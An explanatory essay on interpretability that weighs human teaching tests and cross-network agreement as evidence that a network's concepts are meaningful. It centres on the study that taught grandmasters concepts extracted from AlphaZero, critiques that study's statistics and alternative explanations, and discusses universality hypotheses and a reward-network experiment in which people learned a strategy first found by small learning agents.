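# Teachability and agreement between networks as tests of whether an AI concept is meaningful to people

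## What are the two tests, and what does each claim to show?

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and game-playing systems. Researchers can extract large numbers of candidate concepts from a network. A concept here is a reusable unit of information inside the network that affects what the network does, whether or not people have a name for it. Some candidates match familiar ideas, some are artifacts of the extraction method, and some may be distinctions that no person has ever drawn. Two tests help sort them. A teaching test checks whether people who see examples of a concept can then apply it to new examples. An agreement test checks whether networks that learned separately contain matching versions of the concept.

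For example, researchers trained a language model on games of Othello, a board game, and then tried to read the position on the board from the model's internal state. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field, reports that the first team looked for black pieces and white pieces, and could find them only with a fairly complicated decoder. Later work showed that a very simple decoder was enough if researchers looked instead for the pieces of the player about to move and the pieces of the opponent. So the candidate concept is "this square holds an opponent's piece".

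When a network processes an input, each of its artificial neurons produces a number called its activation. The activations of one layer form a list h = (h₁, …, hₙ), which is a point in n-dimensional space. A direction in that space is another list, v = (v₁, …, vₙ), and the score v·h = v₁h₁ + … + vₙhₙ measures how far the network's current state lies along it. If the score is high when a given square on a game board holds an opponent's piece and low otherwise, v can represent that concept and is called a concept vector. Researchers look for directions because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Directions capture a lot, but not everything. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle.

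This also explains why the search for colours went badly. A piece is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is Black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player to move is White. No weighted sum of "whose piece" and "whose turn" gives the piece's colour. The network's concept was simple, but the researchers had started by looking for a different one, based on colour.

People can clearly learn this concept, since anyone who plays Othello has it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes a harder, imaginary case called "superhuman chess concept 23". The model teaches a person the concept through examples and quizzes, and the person then predicts whether it applies to a new chess position. The prediction is correct if it matches the network's own classification. In the best-known real experiment of this kind, researchers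 taught chess grandmasters concepts from the program AlphaZero.

The agreement test checks whether other, independently trained networks have the same concept. Each network starts from its own random internal values and learns without copying anything from the others, though some networks are more independent than others. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the earliest work compared a network with retrained versions of itself and found that many neurons matched closely. Later comparisons also changed the design, the data or the training goal, which makes a match more surprising.

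The agreement test also depends on what it means for a second network to have the same concept. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) separates four ways two networks can be alike: they may give the same outputs, compute them by the same steps, contain the same information, or have individual parts that do the same job. An agreement test on a concept has to examine the networks' internals, because two Othello networks could choose identical moves while only one of them keeps track of the opponent's pieces in any recognisable form.

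### Four properties behind one word

People who call a concept "meaningful" may have any of four things in mind, and a concept can have one without the others.

One is that the network really uses the concept. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes three conditions for this from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, so that a decoder can recover it. Removing that information must make the network worse at its task. Inserting the pattern where it does not belong must make the network err in a predictable way, for example by treating an empty square as an opponent's piece. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) cites an intervention of this last kind, in which Anthropic's researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature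 of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its normal maximum. Asked for the best way to a grocery store down the street, the model recommended walking before the change and walking across the bridge after it. This shows what the feature can do to the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength.

Another is that the concept captures something about the world, beyond the network and its training set. The Othello concept does, because the piece is really there. A network that sorts X-rays might instead rely on a stamp that one hospital puts on its images, and use that concept just as thoroughly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that good predictors must represent real structure, since their success on new cases would otherwise be a miracle. This is a reasonable argument about a network as a whole, but it doesn't show that each concept in the network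 captures real structure, since the stamp also predicts well as long as the new X-rays come from the same hospitals.

A concept may also be meaningful in the sense that people already have it. Image classifiers develop internal detectors for fur and car windows without being specifically trained to, and people recognise both concepts immediately.

Last, people may be able to learn a concept they lack. A commenter on John Wentworth's essay *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) gives the example of zero, which some ancient cultures lacked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" only for concepts that matter to a network's computation and that people could never understand, however much help they had. Whether any exist is an open question.

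Acquiring a concept takes more than being able to refer to it. In the same discussion, Wentworth notes that people can talk about the typical DNA sequence of a tree, and even reason about what it would predict, although it is far too long for anyone to hold in mind. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, similarly distinguish designating a representation, by its coordinates or by a procedure that finds it, from interpreting it. A researcher can locate a concept vector, measure it and intervene on it without knowing what it distinguishes.

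A teaching test gives direct evidence of whether people can learn the concept, or at least whether the people tested can learn it from the examples given in the time allowed. Testing them before the lesson also gives some evidence of whether they already knew it. The test gives no direct evidence that the network uses the concept, because showing that requires intervening on the network. It also gives no direct evidence that the concept is true to the world, since people could learn to spot the hospital stamp in a minute.

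An agreement test directly measures recurrence, which is none of the four. A concept that turns up in many separate networks is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Its recurrence is evidence that it captures something about the world, but only after one has ruled out other things the networks share as the cause. Recurrence does not show that the networks use the concept, since several networks can carry the same information without using it. It also doesn't show whether people have the concept or could acquire it, unless some further premise connects networks to people.

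### Learned and learnable concepts

An appendix to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper contains one candidate for that premise and distinguishes two kinds of universality. Universality of learned concepts is the claim that, at sufficient scale, all neural systems develop the same concepts and mechanisms, perhaps only if they share an environment or task. Universality of learnable concepts is the claim that people can understand a network's concepts, even ones they do not share, if given the right explanation. The explanation must be short and readable by people. Its length should grow more slowly than the size of the network and should not depend on the number of inputs, so a table of the network's output for every possible position would not count.

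Agreement tests are meant to provide evidence of learned universality, and teaching tests are meant to provide evidence of learnable universality. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that learned universality directly entails learnable universality. If they are right, enough agreement between networks would make teaching tests unnecessary.

Whether it is right depends on whether "all neural systems" includes people. Suppose every member of some class of learners ends up with concept c. If the class includes people, then people have c and can evidently acquire it. If the class contains only artificial networks, nothing follows about people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to intend the wider class, since they expect the problem of unshared concepts to shrink with scale if learned universality is true. This is a natural reading, because brains are neural systems.

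But even then, people may not meet the claim's conditions. Engineers can meet the condition "at sufficient scale" by building a larger network, but people can't enlarge their brains. If a concept appears only above some size, people may fall below it. The condition of a shared environment is no easier to meet when the network has trained on protein sequences or on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

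If people are among the learners that converge on a concept, they already have it and don't need to be taught it. The interesting cases for teaching tests are concepts that people lack, and for those, learned universality with people included is currently false. One could instead claim that people would form the concept if they had the network's experience, as islanders near the equator would form the concept of snow if they saw some. That is plausible for snow, but the general claim is too close to learnable universality to support it independently.

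Pierucci and colleagues reject the inference from agreement between networks to accessibility to people. They treat the geometric form of a representation, its universality across networks and its accessibility to people as separate dimensions, and argue that two networks could converge on a distinction that no human description fits. They also give a mathematical argument that many such distinctions are possible. If a network has infinitely many possible internal states, there are uncountably many ways to divide those states into two groups but only countably many finite descriptions, so most divisions have no description. Real networks have finitely many states, but N states can still be divided in 2ᴺ ways, far too many for each to have a compact description. Pierucci and colleagues specify that this concerns possible distinctions, not the ones that trained networks use, which are a tiny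 and far from random selection. The argument also covers only description, whereas people learn to recognise faces and accents that they could not describe, and a teaching test would count that ability.

### From convergence to comprehensibility

The thought that agreement between networks is good news for human understanding has a respectable argument behind it. Its ingredients are in Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which splits the hypothesis into claims about the world, about learners in general and about people. Spelled out, and extended to concepts that people do not have yet, it goes like this:

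1. One world. Networks and people learn about the same world, and that world allows short summaries. A gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox one needs only its angle of rotation.
2. Similar pressures. Every learner has limited memory and computation and has to predict things, so every learner gains by finding such summaries.
3. Similar concepts. Separately trained networks therefore arrive at roughly the same concepts.
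4. People included. People are learners in the same world under the same pressures, so they have these concepts too, or could acquire them. **This is the step that needs evidence.**
5. Hence a concept that recurs across networks is one that people can understand.

Agreement tests can support step 3, but they do not establish step 4, no matter how many networks they compare. Wentworth also treats the match with human concepts as an empirical claim that needs real-world testing. That claim covers only the concepts of everyday thought and language, so extending it to unfamiliar concepts would require further evidence.

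The pressures in step 2 may also be less uniform than they look. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), an essay that accepts much of the convergence, compares it to the evolution of sharks and dolphins, which came to look alike because both had to swim fast. In this view, similar learners form similar concepts under similar conditions, and a change in the conditions can undo the likeness. The essay gives the example of an image classifier that agrees with people about ordinary photographs of apples but confidently reports a toaster after a change to the pixels that people barely notice. The gap narrowed when researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image. Getting such a classifier to label a cloud a mountain required adding a dark outline and turning the white into snow, which makes the image look more like a mountain to people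 too. So some designs of network can converge with people on some concepts.

Comparing AI models with brains is one way to look for evidence on step 4. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have found similar representations in artificial and biological networks in some cases, but that the extent of the match remains controversial. *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, a poster by Shen, Zhao and colleagues at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compares 630 AI models with brain scans of four people looking at natural images. A design like this can show only what people's brains already represent when they look at familiar things. For a concept that people do not have, the direct evidence on step 4 comes from a teaching test.

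### Strong and weak universality

The scope of step 3 depends on which version of universality one accepts. As Ronge and colleagues put it, strong universality holds that all networks necessarily converge on the same fundamental units, while weak universality holds that networks with a similar task, data and design end up with similar features. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable networks approach one shared picture of reality whatever their data and goals, is a strong version.

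Bereska and Gavves, whom Ronge and colleagues cite for the distinction between strong and weak universality, limit even the strong version to networks with similar tasks, data and training techniques. The weak version is only that networks reach analogous solutions that follow common principles, while the specific features may vary with the network's design or random starting point.

The choice of definition changes how one reads results. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine rearrangements of a set of objects, such as the ways of shuffling five items. All the networks used the same family of algorithm, but they built it from different mathematical representations of the shuffles. Across 50 random starting points on the five-item task, some representations appeared often, others less often and one never. Chughtai and colleagues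 count this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality, which is correct on Bereska and Gavves's definitions. On Ronge and colleagues' wording, the result is a problem even for weak universality, because the features differed although the task, data and design were the same. A single counterexample from a toy task does not show how common such differences are in large networks.

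If strong universality held for all learners and not just networks, step 4 would follow, but no test of agreement between networks could establish that it does. Weak universality is easier to support, but it covers people only as far as they share the network's task and data. They largely do for photographs of apples, but not for a game that a program has played against itself millions of times. In that case, someone has to try teaching people the program's concepts to find out whether they can understand them.

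## What happened when grandmasters were taught AlphaZero's concepts?

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure uses the network to explore continuations and choose a move. The program is much stronger than any person, so it may well have concepts that people lack.

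Researchers began by looking for concepts that people already have. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained simple decoders to predict familiar concepts from the network's activations, such as whether the player to move has both bishops, or how freely the pieces can move. They took some concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and programmed 116 others. Many of the decoders worked badly on the untrained network and improved quickly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. By 128,000 steps, the relative piece values in the network's evaluations were also close to those chess players use.

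A network without human teachers ended up with information about many human concepts, which is evidence that networks and people share some concepts, at least in chess. But a decoder trained on a human concept can find only that concept. When McGrath and colleagues used a method that did not start from human concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns it found in the later layers. They ended by asking whether people could learn something new from the program.

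In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that are part of machine knowledge (M) but not human knowledge (H). They write this set as M−H. Most interpretability research looks at the overlap, M∩H. Their example of knowledge in M−H is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a move that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

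"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that it helps with some task, as the concept of a beak helps people recognise birds, and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. In practice, something counts as a concept if one agent can teach it to another and the second agent then does better at the task. Teachability is therefore part of the definition, and a direction in AlphaZero's activations that it relied on in every game would not qualify if no learner could pick it up from examples.

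### From a plan to a vector

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that explain plans, or sequences of moves with a purpose. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose during its search with lines that the search had rated as clearly worse. According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a rejected line had to be at least 0.20 lower in estimated value, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, or the search had to have visited it noticeably less often. When two lines are about equally good, the choice between them may be arbitrary, with no concept to explain it.

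Suppose the chosen line is better because it increases some concept, such as the activity of White's pieces. A vector v for that concept should then score higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. Let h⁺(t) be the network's activations after t moves of the chosen line, and h⁻(t, j) the activations after t moves of a rejected line that branches off at step j. The researchers solve this problem:

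minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v·h⁺(t) ≥ v·h⁻(t, j) for every t up to T and every j up to J.

The researchers reverse the inequality for plans that work by preventing something. They minimise a quantity that favours sparse vectors, in which most components are zero, to implement the idea that a concept contains nothing irrelevant.

For example, suppose the activations are just two numbers, (3, 1) on the chosen line and (1, 2) on the rejected line. The vector (1, 0) passes because it gives scores of 3 and 1, and (0, −1) passes because it gives −1 and −2. If the chosen line must score at least 1 higher, the smallest vector that works is (0.5, 0), which uses only the first number. This margin is not in the published formula, but some such addition is necessary because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy every inequality and have the smallest possible size.

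The real problem is much less constrained than the example. Schut and colleagues followed lines for five or ten moves, counting both sides, which gives at most a few dozen inequalities per starting position, while v has 16,384 components in the layers they searched for new concepts. A huge number of vectors will satisfy the inequalities, and the sparsest one need not correspond to anything the network uses as a unit. They acknowledge that many of their candidate concepts are already known to people or apply to only one position.

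They therefore checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. Schut (2025) retells the study in a doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, and reports that on positions not used to find the vector, the inequalities held 90 to 92% of the time for puzzles sorted by strategic theme and 73 to 77% of the time for concepts from Stockfish. Pushing the network's activations towards the vector for a theme could also improve its choice of moves in puzzles on that theme. This is evidence that the network uses those vectors, but the themes were all familiar to people.

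### Choosing puzzles and filtering for novelty

Chess players can't learn directly from a vector, so the researchers turned each concept's vector into puzzles. A position counts as a prototype of a concept if AlphaZero's chosen line scores higher on that concept's vector than a rejected line at every step. Each puzzle shows the player a prototype position, and the solution is AlphaZero's move.

The researchers filtered both the concepts and the puzzles. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions in which the final network disagreed about the best move with an earlier version rated 75 Elo points lower. A 75-point gap in Elo, the standard chess rating, means the stronger side should score about 61% of the points. They also kept only concepts that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples. For the human study, Schut explains, they removed positions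 whose solutions were already known to chess theory and positions in which AlphaZero's evaluation was unstable.

Novelty is harder to establish, because nobody has a list of everything that chess players know. Schut and colleagues used games as a substitute. They ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. For each collection they calculated a set of basis vectors, which are directions that one can combine in different amounts to rebuild the activations. They then measured how well k of these directions could rebuild the concept vector:

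novelty(v) = min ‖v − (b₁u₁ + … + bₖuₖ)‖² − min ‖v − (c₁w₁ + … + cₖwₖ)‖²

Here u₁, …, uₖ come from human games and w₁, …, wₖ from AlphaZero's. Each minimum is over the weights, b or c, and gives the error left by the best possible reconstruction. Suppose human games vary only in the first two of three activations, while AlphaZero's games vary in all three. The vector (0, 0, 1) then has an error of 1 with the human directions and 0 with AlphaZero's, so its novelty score is 1. The vector (1, 0, 0) has no error with either set, so its score is 0. Schut and colleagues accepted a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had reached this stage.

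The researchers also counted how many independent directions each collection of games occupies. In the last layer of the network's main body, AlphaZero's games occupied 8,269 and human games 7,857. In a layer that feeds into the choice of move, the numbers were 6,771 and 6,544. The counts for the raw board positions were nearly equal, at 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for people, so the difference does not simply reflect more varied positions in AlphaZero's games.

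This is weaker evidence of novelty than it may seem. The human side of the comparison includes only AlphaZero's representations of positions that people reached, not what the players were thinking or ideas they knew but had no occasion to use. The concept vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, so one would expect directions from those games to rebuild them somewhat better than directions from human games, and a concept passes however small that advantage is. The filter can remove concepts plainly present in human games, but it cannot show that a grandmaster has never thought of the ones that remain.

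### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

One puzzle illustrates this kind of novelty. The grandmaster who tried it chose a natural developing move, 9.Be3, which puts White's bishop on e3 on move nine. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 instead. Black can attack the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

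Provoking a weakness like this is a familiar idea. More surprising is a queen sacrifice in one possible continuation. Black castles, the two sides exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black's other knight then jumps to g4, opening a line for Black's bishop to attack the queen. White takes the knight with a pawn, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

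A second puzzle for this concept looks quite different. White plays a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2, to prepare a pawn sacrifice on b4, in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed the ideas in both puzzles and called the pawn move "not natural" after seeing AlphaZero's analysis.

Schut and colleagues suggest that both puzzles use tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to pursue long-term goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They admit that this description may miss much of the concept, and that it is unclear what makes the concept distinct for AlphaZero. They also found statistical links between the new vector and the labelled concepts of controlling space and recapturing pieces. Because the concept still has no definition, the only way to check whether a player has learned it is to see what they do in new positions.

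### The lesson and the scores

Four grandmasters took part, all of them current or former world champions. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess website Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The journal article does not show who got which score. Kramnik also co-wrote the 2022 study and had analysed AlphaZero's games for it, so at least one of the four already knew the program's style well.

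The study had three phases, which the players completed at home. In phase 1, they had two hours to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They wrote down their move, or a ranked list of candidates, and their thoughts about the position. In phase 2, they had one hour to study the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main line and some alternatives, which gave a player with 12 puzzles about five minutes for each. In phase 3, they had two hours to solve four new puzzles for each of the same concepts. The researchers had divided the puzzles between phases 1 and 3 at random. They gave no verbal explanations and never told the players which puzzles belonged to which concept.

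An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut adds that a matching move counted as wrong if the player's notes gave incorrect reasoning.

| Grandmaster | Concepts | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 11 |

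All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from 25% to 47%. Nearly half of the gain comes from the first player. The other three went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39. The article does not include these totals, which are the sums of its rows.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The average is right, since a net gain of 11 puzzles across 13 concepts is 0.85 per concept. But the standard error does not fit the other published numbers. The calculations below use those numbers and do not appear in the article.

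The 13 changes add up to 11 puzzles. Two of them are losses of at least one puzzle, so the eight gains must add up to at least 13. The most even split is five gains of two puzzles and three gains of one, which gives a standard deviation of 1.14 and, after dividing by √13, a standard error of 0.32. Any less even pattern would make the standard error larger. Schut and colleagues do not explain in the article how they calculated their standard error of 0.12. The average gain is seven standard errors above zero with their figure, but less than three with 0.32.

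A two-sided sign test, which uses only whether each score went up or down, is inconclusive. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. Taking the size of the changes into account gives stronger evidence. If the lesson made no difference and each player would have solved the same puzzles in either phase, randomly dividing the puzzles between the phases would produce a gap as large as the observed one only a few percent of the time. So the improvement is probably more than luck in which puzzles came first, though the evidence is much weaker than a standard error of 0.12 suggests.

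The results can't show which concepts the players learned. On the concept behind the bishop move, the grandmaster went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. If this player could have solved exactly two of those eight puzzles without any lesson, the random division would have put both of them in phase 3 about 21% of the time. Schut and colleagues conclude that most of the concepts were learnable, but they tested each concept on only one person with a few puzzles, so only the overall average provides much evidence.

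"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" describes the study as a proof of concept and says that drawing statistical conclusions would take a larger one. The researchers chose world-class players because they thought that only people at the edge of human knowledge could learn what lies just beyond it, but there are few such players and they have little time. The researchers couldn't tell in advance which concepts people could learn, so they gave each player different ones in order to try more of them.

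### What else could explain the improvement?

After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a player knows that the obvious move is often wrong in these puzzles. Looking harder for strange moves could raise the player's score on any AlphaZero puzzles, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility. They reply that top players already look for non-obvious ideas routinely and are arguably harder to prime than weaker players, but they say the size of the effect is unclear.

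The reply is plausible but not conclusive. Grandmasters look for unusual moves in their own games too, but the lesson could change how far they trust those moves. To test this, a comparison group could study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions in phase 2 and then take the same final test. If they improved just as much, the concepts would not explain the gain. The researchers made this kind of comparison when they taught concepts to networks, but not when they taught people. With so few players, it would be easier to add puzzles on untaught concepts to phase 3.

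*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess experiment that compared learners who got no explanation, a placebo explanation, or an explanation they could act on. The learners practised two basic tactics, forks and pins, with recommended moves. Each puzzle had only one correct sequence of moves, which makes scoring simple.

The Lichess blogger doubts how much the grandmasters learned. The blogger argues that strong players often know the relevant idea and see it in the position, but reject it because they miss a critical move several steps later. In the bishop puzzle, a player might consider provoking the pawn to h6 but see no point in it without spotting the queen sacrifice. The player would then be lacking calculation, not the concept. Schut gives a similar account of another puzzle, in which AlphaZero moves its queen into the corner. The move is safe only because of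 precise tactics that a person would struggle to work out.

This objection mainly affects the claim that the concepts were new to the players. One hour of study is unlikely to have improved a grandmaster's calculation much, so weak calculation can explain the low scores in phase 1 more easily than the rise in phase 3. But the lesson could have taught players to spend more time on a familiar idea, which would raise their scores without teaching them a new concept. They could also have learned a simpler rule that happens to lead to AlphaZero's move.

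The test measures agreement with AlphaZero's moves, which is not always the same as good chess. In one puzzle, AlphaZero pushes a pawn to force a draw. The grandmaster objected that other moves also drew without any risk and would have given a human opponent the chance to go wrong. AlphaZero trained against itself, an equally strong opponent, so it has no reason to prefer a draw that is hard for the other side. Another drawn position had many reasonable moves, and Schut counts that puzzle as a failure of the method for choosing prototypes. The researchers did not require a clear gap between the best move and the rest, because that would have left mostly short tactical puzzles and few strategic ones.

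When several moves are about equally good, AlphaZero's choice may depend on the training run. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and compared the networks' preferences in the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening where many players consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two networks gave the pawn move a6 a probability of at least 86%, and the other two gave the knight move Nf6 at least 89%. These preferences are a reason to check each puzzle solution against other training runs before marking a grandmaster wrong, although they were measured before any search and so do not show that the solutions would change.

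Counting a matched first move as a solution can also overstate how much of AlphaZero's plan a player found. Schut describes a player who solved two more puzzles after being taught a concept about controlling the centre. In one phase 3 puzzle, the player found AlphaZero's knight move but missed a later retreat of the other knight to its starting square, which Schut presents as typical of AlphaZero's unconventional approach.

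### Later work

No replication or larger version of the human study appears to have come out by late 2026, but some later research has taken up other parts of the project. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the search for concepts behind plans to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, and its code is public. This is useful because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the original extraction.

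*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess positions. It studies a different network, which plays standard chess at grandmaster level but drops towards amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Some of a network's apparent concepts may therefore work only in familiar types of position. Nobody seems to have tested whether AlphaZero's concepts, or the grandmasters' versions of them, carry over to Chess960.

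Evidence from Go also suggests that people learn from superhuman programs without anyone extracting concepts from them. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) cites findings that human play improved significantly after AlphaGo. These findings cover far more people than four grandmasters, but they don't identify a particular concept in the network and show that players learned it.

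Another team could repeat the human part of the chess study without access to AlphaZero, because Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles they used. They withheld the players' individual answers for privacy, so the new team would have to collect its own baseline. It could teach several players the same concepts and include a group that studies unrelated positions.

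## Can people pass a teaching test without learning the network's concept?

People can pass a teaching test without learning the network's concept, because a handful of examples always fits more than one rule. A learner may settle on a substitute rule that is simpler than the concept but gives the same answer most of the time, and may not realize the two differ.

Suppose a network's concept is "Black's king is exposed". A player studies some examples, notices that Black's pawn is on h6 in most of them, and adopts the rule "the pawn is on h6". Moving that pawn often weakens the king's protection, so suppose the rule and the concept agree on 80% of positions. Only the other 20%, where the king is exposed with the pawn still on h7 or safe with the pawn on h6, can reveal the mistake. A test item that uses one of these positions is a diagnostic item.

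If a player's wrong rule agrees with the concept on 80% of positions, the player has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of a perfect score on four positions drawn at random. The grandmasters had four new puzzles for each concept. It takes 14 random positions to bring that chance below 5%, and it would take 59 if the rule and the concept agreed on 95% of positions.

Even with 14 items, a single wrong answer could be a slip, so choosing diagnostic items on purpose is better. On ten diagnostic yes/no items, a player who has the concept should get nearly all right, a player who is guessing should get about five, and a player who follows the substitute rule should get almost none. So a score far below chance is a sign that the lesson taught a different rule.

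### Which examples to teach with

The choice of examples matters in the lesson too. In learning theory, the teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of labelled examples that singles it out from a given set of candidates. Suppose the chess player is considering four rules: the king is exposed, the pawn is on h6, both, or at least one of the two. There are four kinds of position:

| Position | King exposed | Pawn on h6 | Both | At least one |
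|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed king, pawn on h6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Exposed king, pawn on h7 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Safe king, pawn on h6 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Safe king, pawn on h7 | no | no | no | no |

Examples from the top and bottom rows don't help the player choose between the four rules, because all four agree on them. One example from each of the middle rows is enough to separate all four rules, while either one alone leaves two candidates, so the teaching dimension of each rule is two. If each middle row makes up 10% of positions, a teacher who picks positions at random needs 35 examples to have a 95% chance of including both rows.

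This is a problem for lessons based on prototypes, because a position that shows a concept strongly will often also show whatever usually accompanies it, which puts it in the top row. Lessons without negative examples also can't eliminate the rule "at least one", since every position with an exposed king fits it. To reject that rule, the player has to see a safe king with the pawn on h6 and learn that the answer is no. The grandmasters' puzzles were all prototypes, although they also saw some alternative moves in AlphaZero's analysis.

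The teaching dimension depends on which rules the learner is considering, and the teacher can only guess those. A player open to all 16 ways of sorting the four kinds of position would need to see an example of each kind. If the network's concept is not among the rules the learner is considering, the learner can only learn a substitute.

### The reward network experiment

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) taught a machine's strategy to far more people than the chess study did. They recruited 1,155 people online to solve puzzles called reward networks. Each is a diagram of 12 points joined by 30 links, and the player makes ten moves along the links. Each link either loses the player 50 points or earns 0, 100, 200 or 400. The player sees only the links that lead from points already visited.

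In the puzzles, links worth 200 points are available from the start, but every route to the links worth 400 includes at least three losses of 50. A cautious player who never accepts a loss can earn at most 2,000 points, while three losses followed by seven links worth 400 earn 2,650. The machine players were small neural networks that learned by trial and error in about five minutes. They reached the cautious strategy first and the better one later.

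Brinkmann and colleagues divided the participants into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations all the players were people. In the other 15, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation only. Each person in a later generation solved two puzzles alone, saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, and chose one to learn from. On each of four puzzles, the learner watched that player's solution, repeated it with corrections, and then tried the puzzle alone. The learner then solved four new puzzles, which could serve as lessons for the next generation. Nobody was given the same puzzle twice, so memorising a route didn't help on later puzzles.

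In nine of the 15 mixed populations, the machine's strategy survived in every generation. In the other six, people learned it at first, but it died out by the last generation. Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations found the strategy unaided, and four others then learned it from that person. The criterion for survival was lenient, since it required only that the best player in a generation average more than 2,000 points.

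The experiment also measured in three ways what people had learned. The points and the shares of matching moves below are converted from the coefficients of the published statistical models, and the shares are for a typical player.

| Measure | Mixed populations | Human-only populations |
|---|---|---|
| Points per puzzle, first generation of learners | 1,887 | 1,482 |
| Points per puzzle, last generation | 1,815 | 1,586 |
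| Moves matching the machine's, first generation of learners | 80% | 56% |
| Moves matching the machine's, last generation | 74% | 59% |
| Described the strategy before the lesson | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Described the strategy after the lesson | 39.8% | 1.9% |

Players in the human-only populations matched more than half of the machine's moves, although almost none of them knew its strategy. This is probably because the machine's strategy and the cautious one, which avoids losses, often recommend the same move. With seven moves left, three losses followed by four links worth 400 earn 1,450 points, slightly more than seven links worth 200. With six moves left, the cautious route earns more. So late in a round, the machine may also choose the 200 link if the player has avoided losses until then. Anyone who has reached the links worth 400 will also take them, whatever their strategy. The early losses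 show whether a player has learned the machine's strategy, but averaging over all ten moves dilutes that evidence.

The points participants earned are closer to what they cared about, but points can rise for reasons other than learning the concept. Many participants wrote that they looked for two nodes joined by good links and went back and forth between them, which helps whether or not they take early losses.

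The written strategies are the best evidence that people took an idea from the lesson. In each later generation of the mixed populations, between 30% and 50% of people described accepting losses on purpose, and almost none had done so before the lesson. The human-only populations had lessons of the same form and hardly changed, so practice and watching another player do not explain the difference. Three annotators coded the answers without knowing which population each came from, and their codes agreed closely. But this measure can miss people who used the strategy without describing it. It can also include people who could describe the strategy but not carry it out. In one pilot, three of ten people understood the strategy but struggled to execute it.

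### Whose strategy is "accept early losses"?

"Accept early losses" is a human summary of what the machine players did. The machine's network estimates the value of each available move from the rewards in view and the moves so far. It might track the hidden level it has reached, the number of moves left, or something else. Brinkmann and colleagues compared the behaviour of people and machines, and did not look for a concept inside the network. They knew the best strategy because they had designed the puzzles to reward it.

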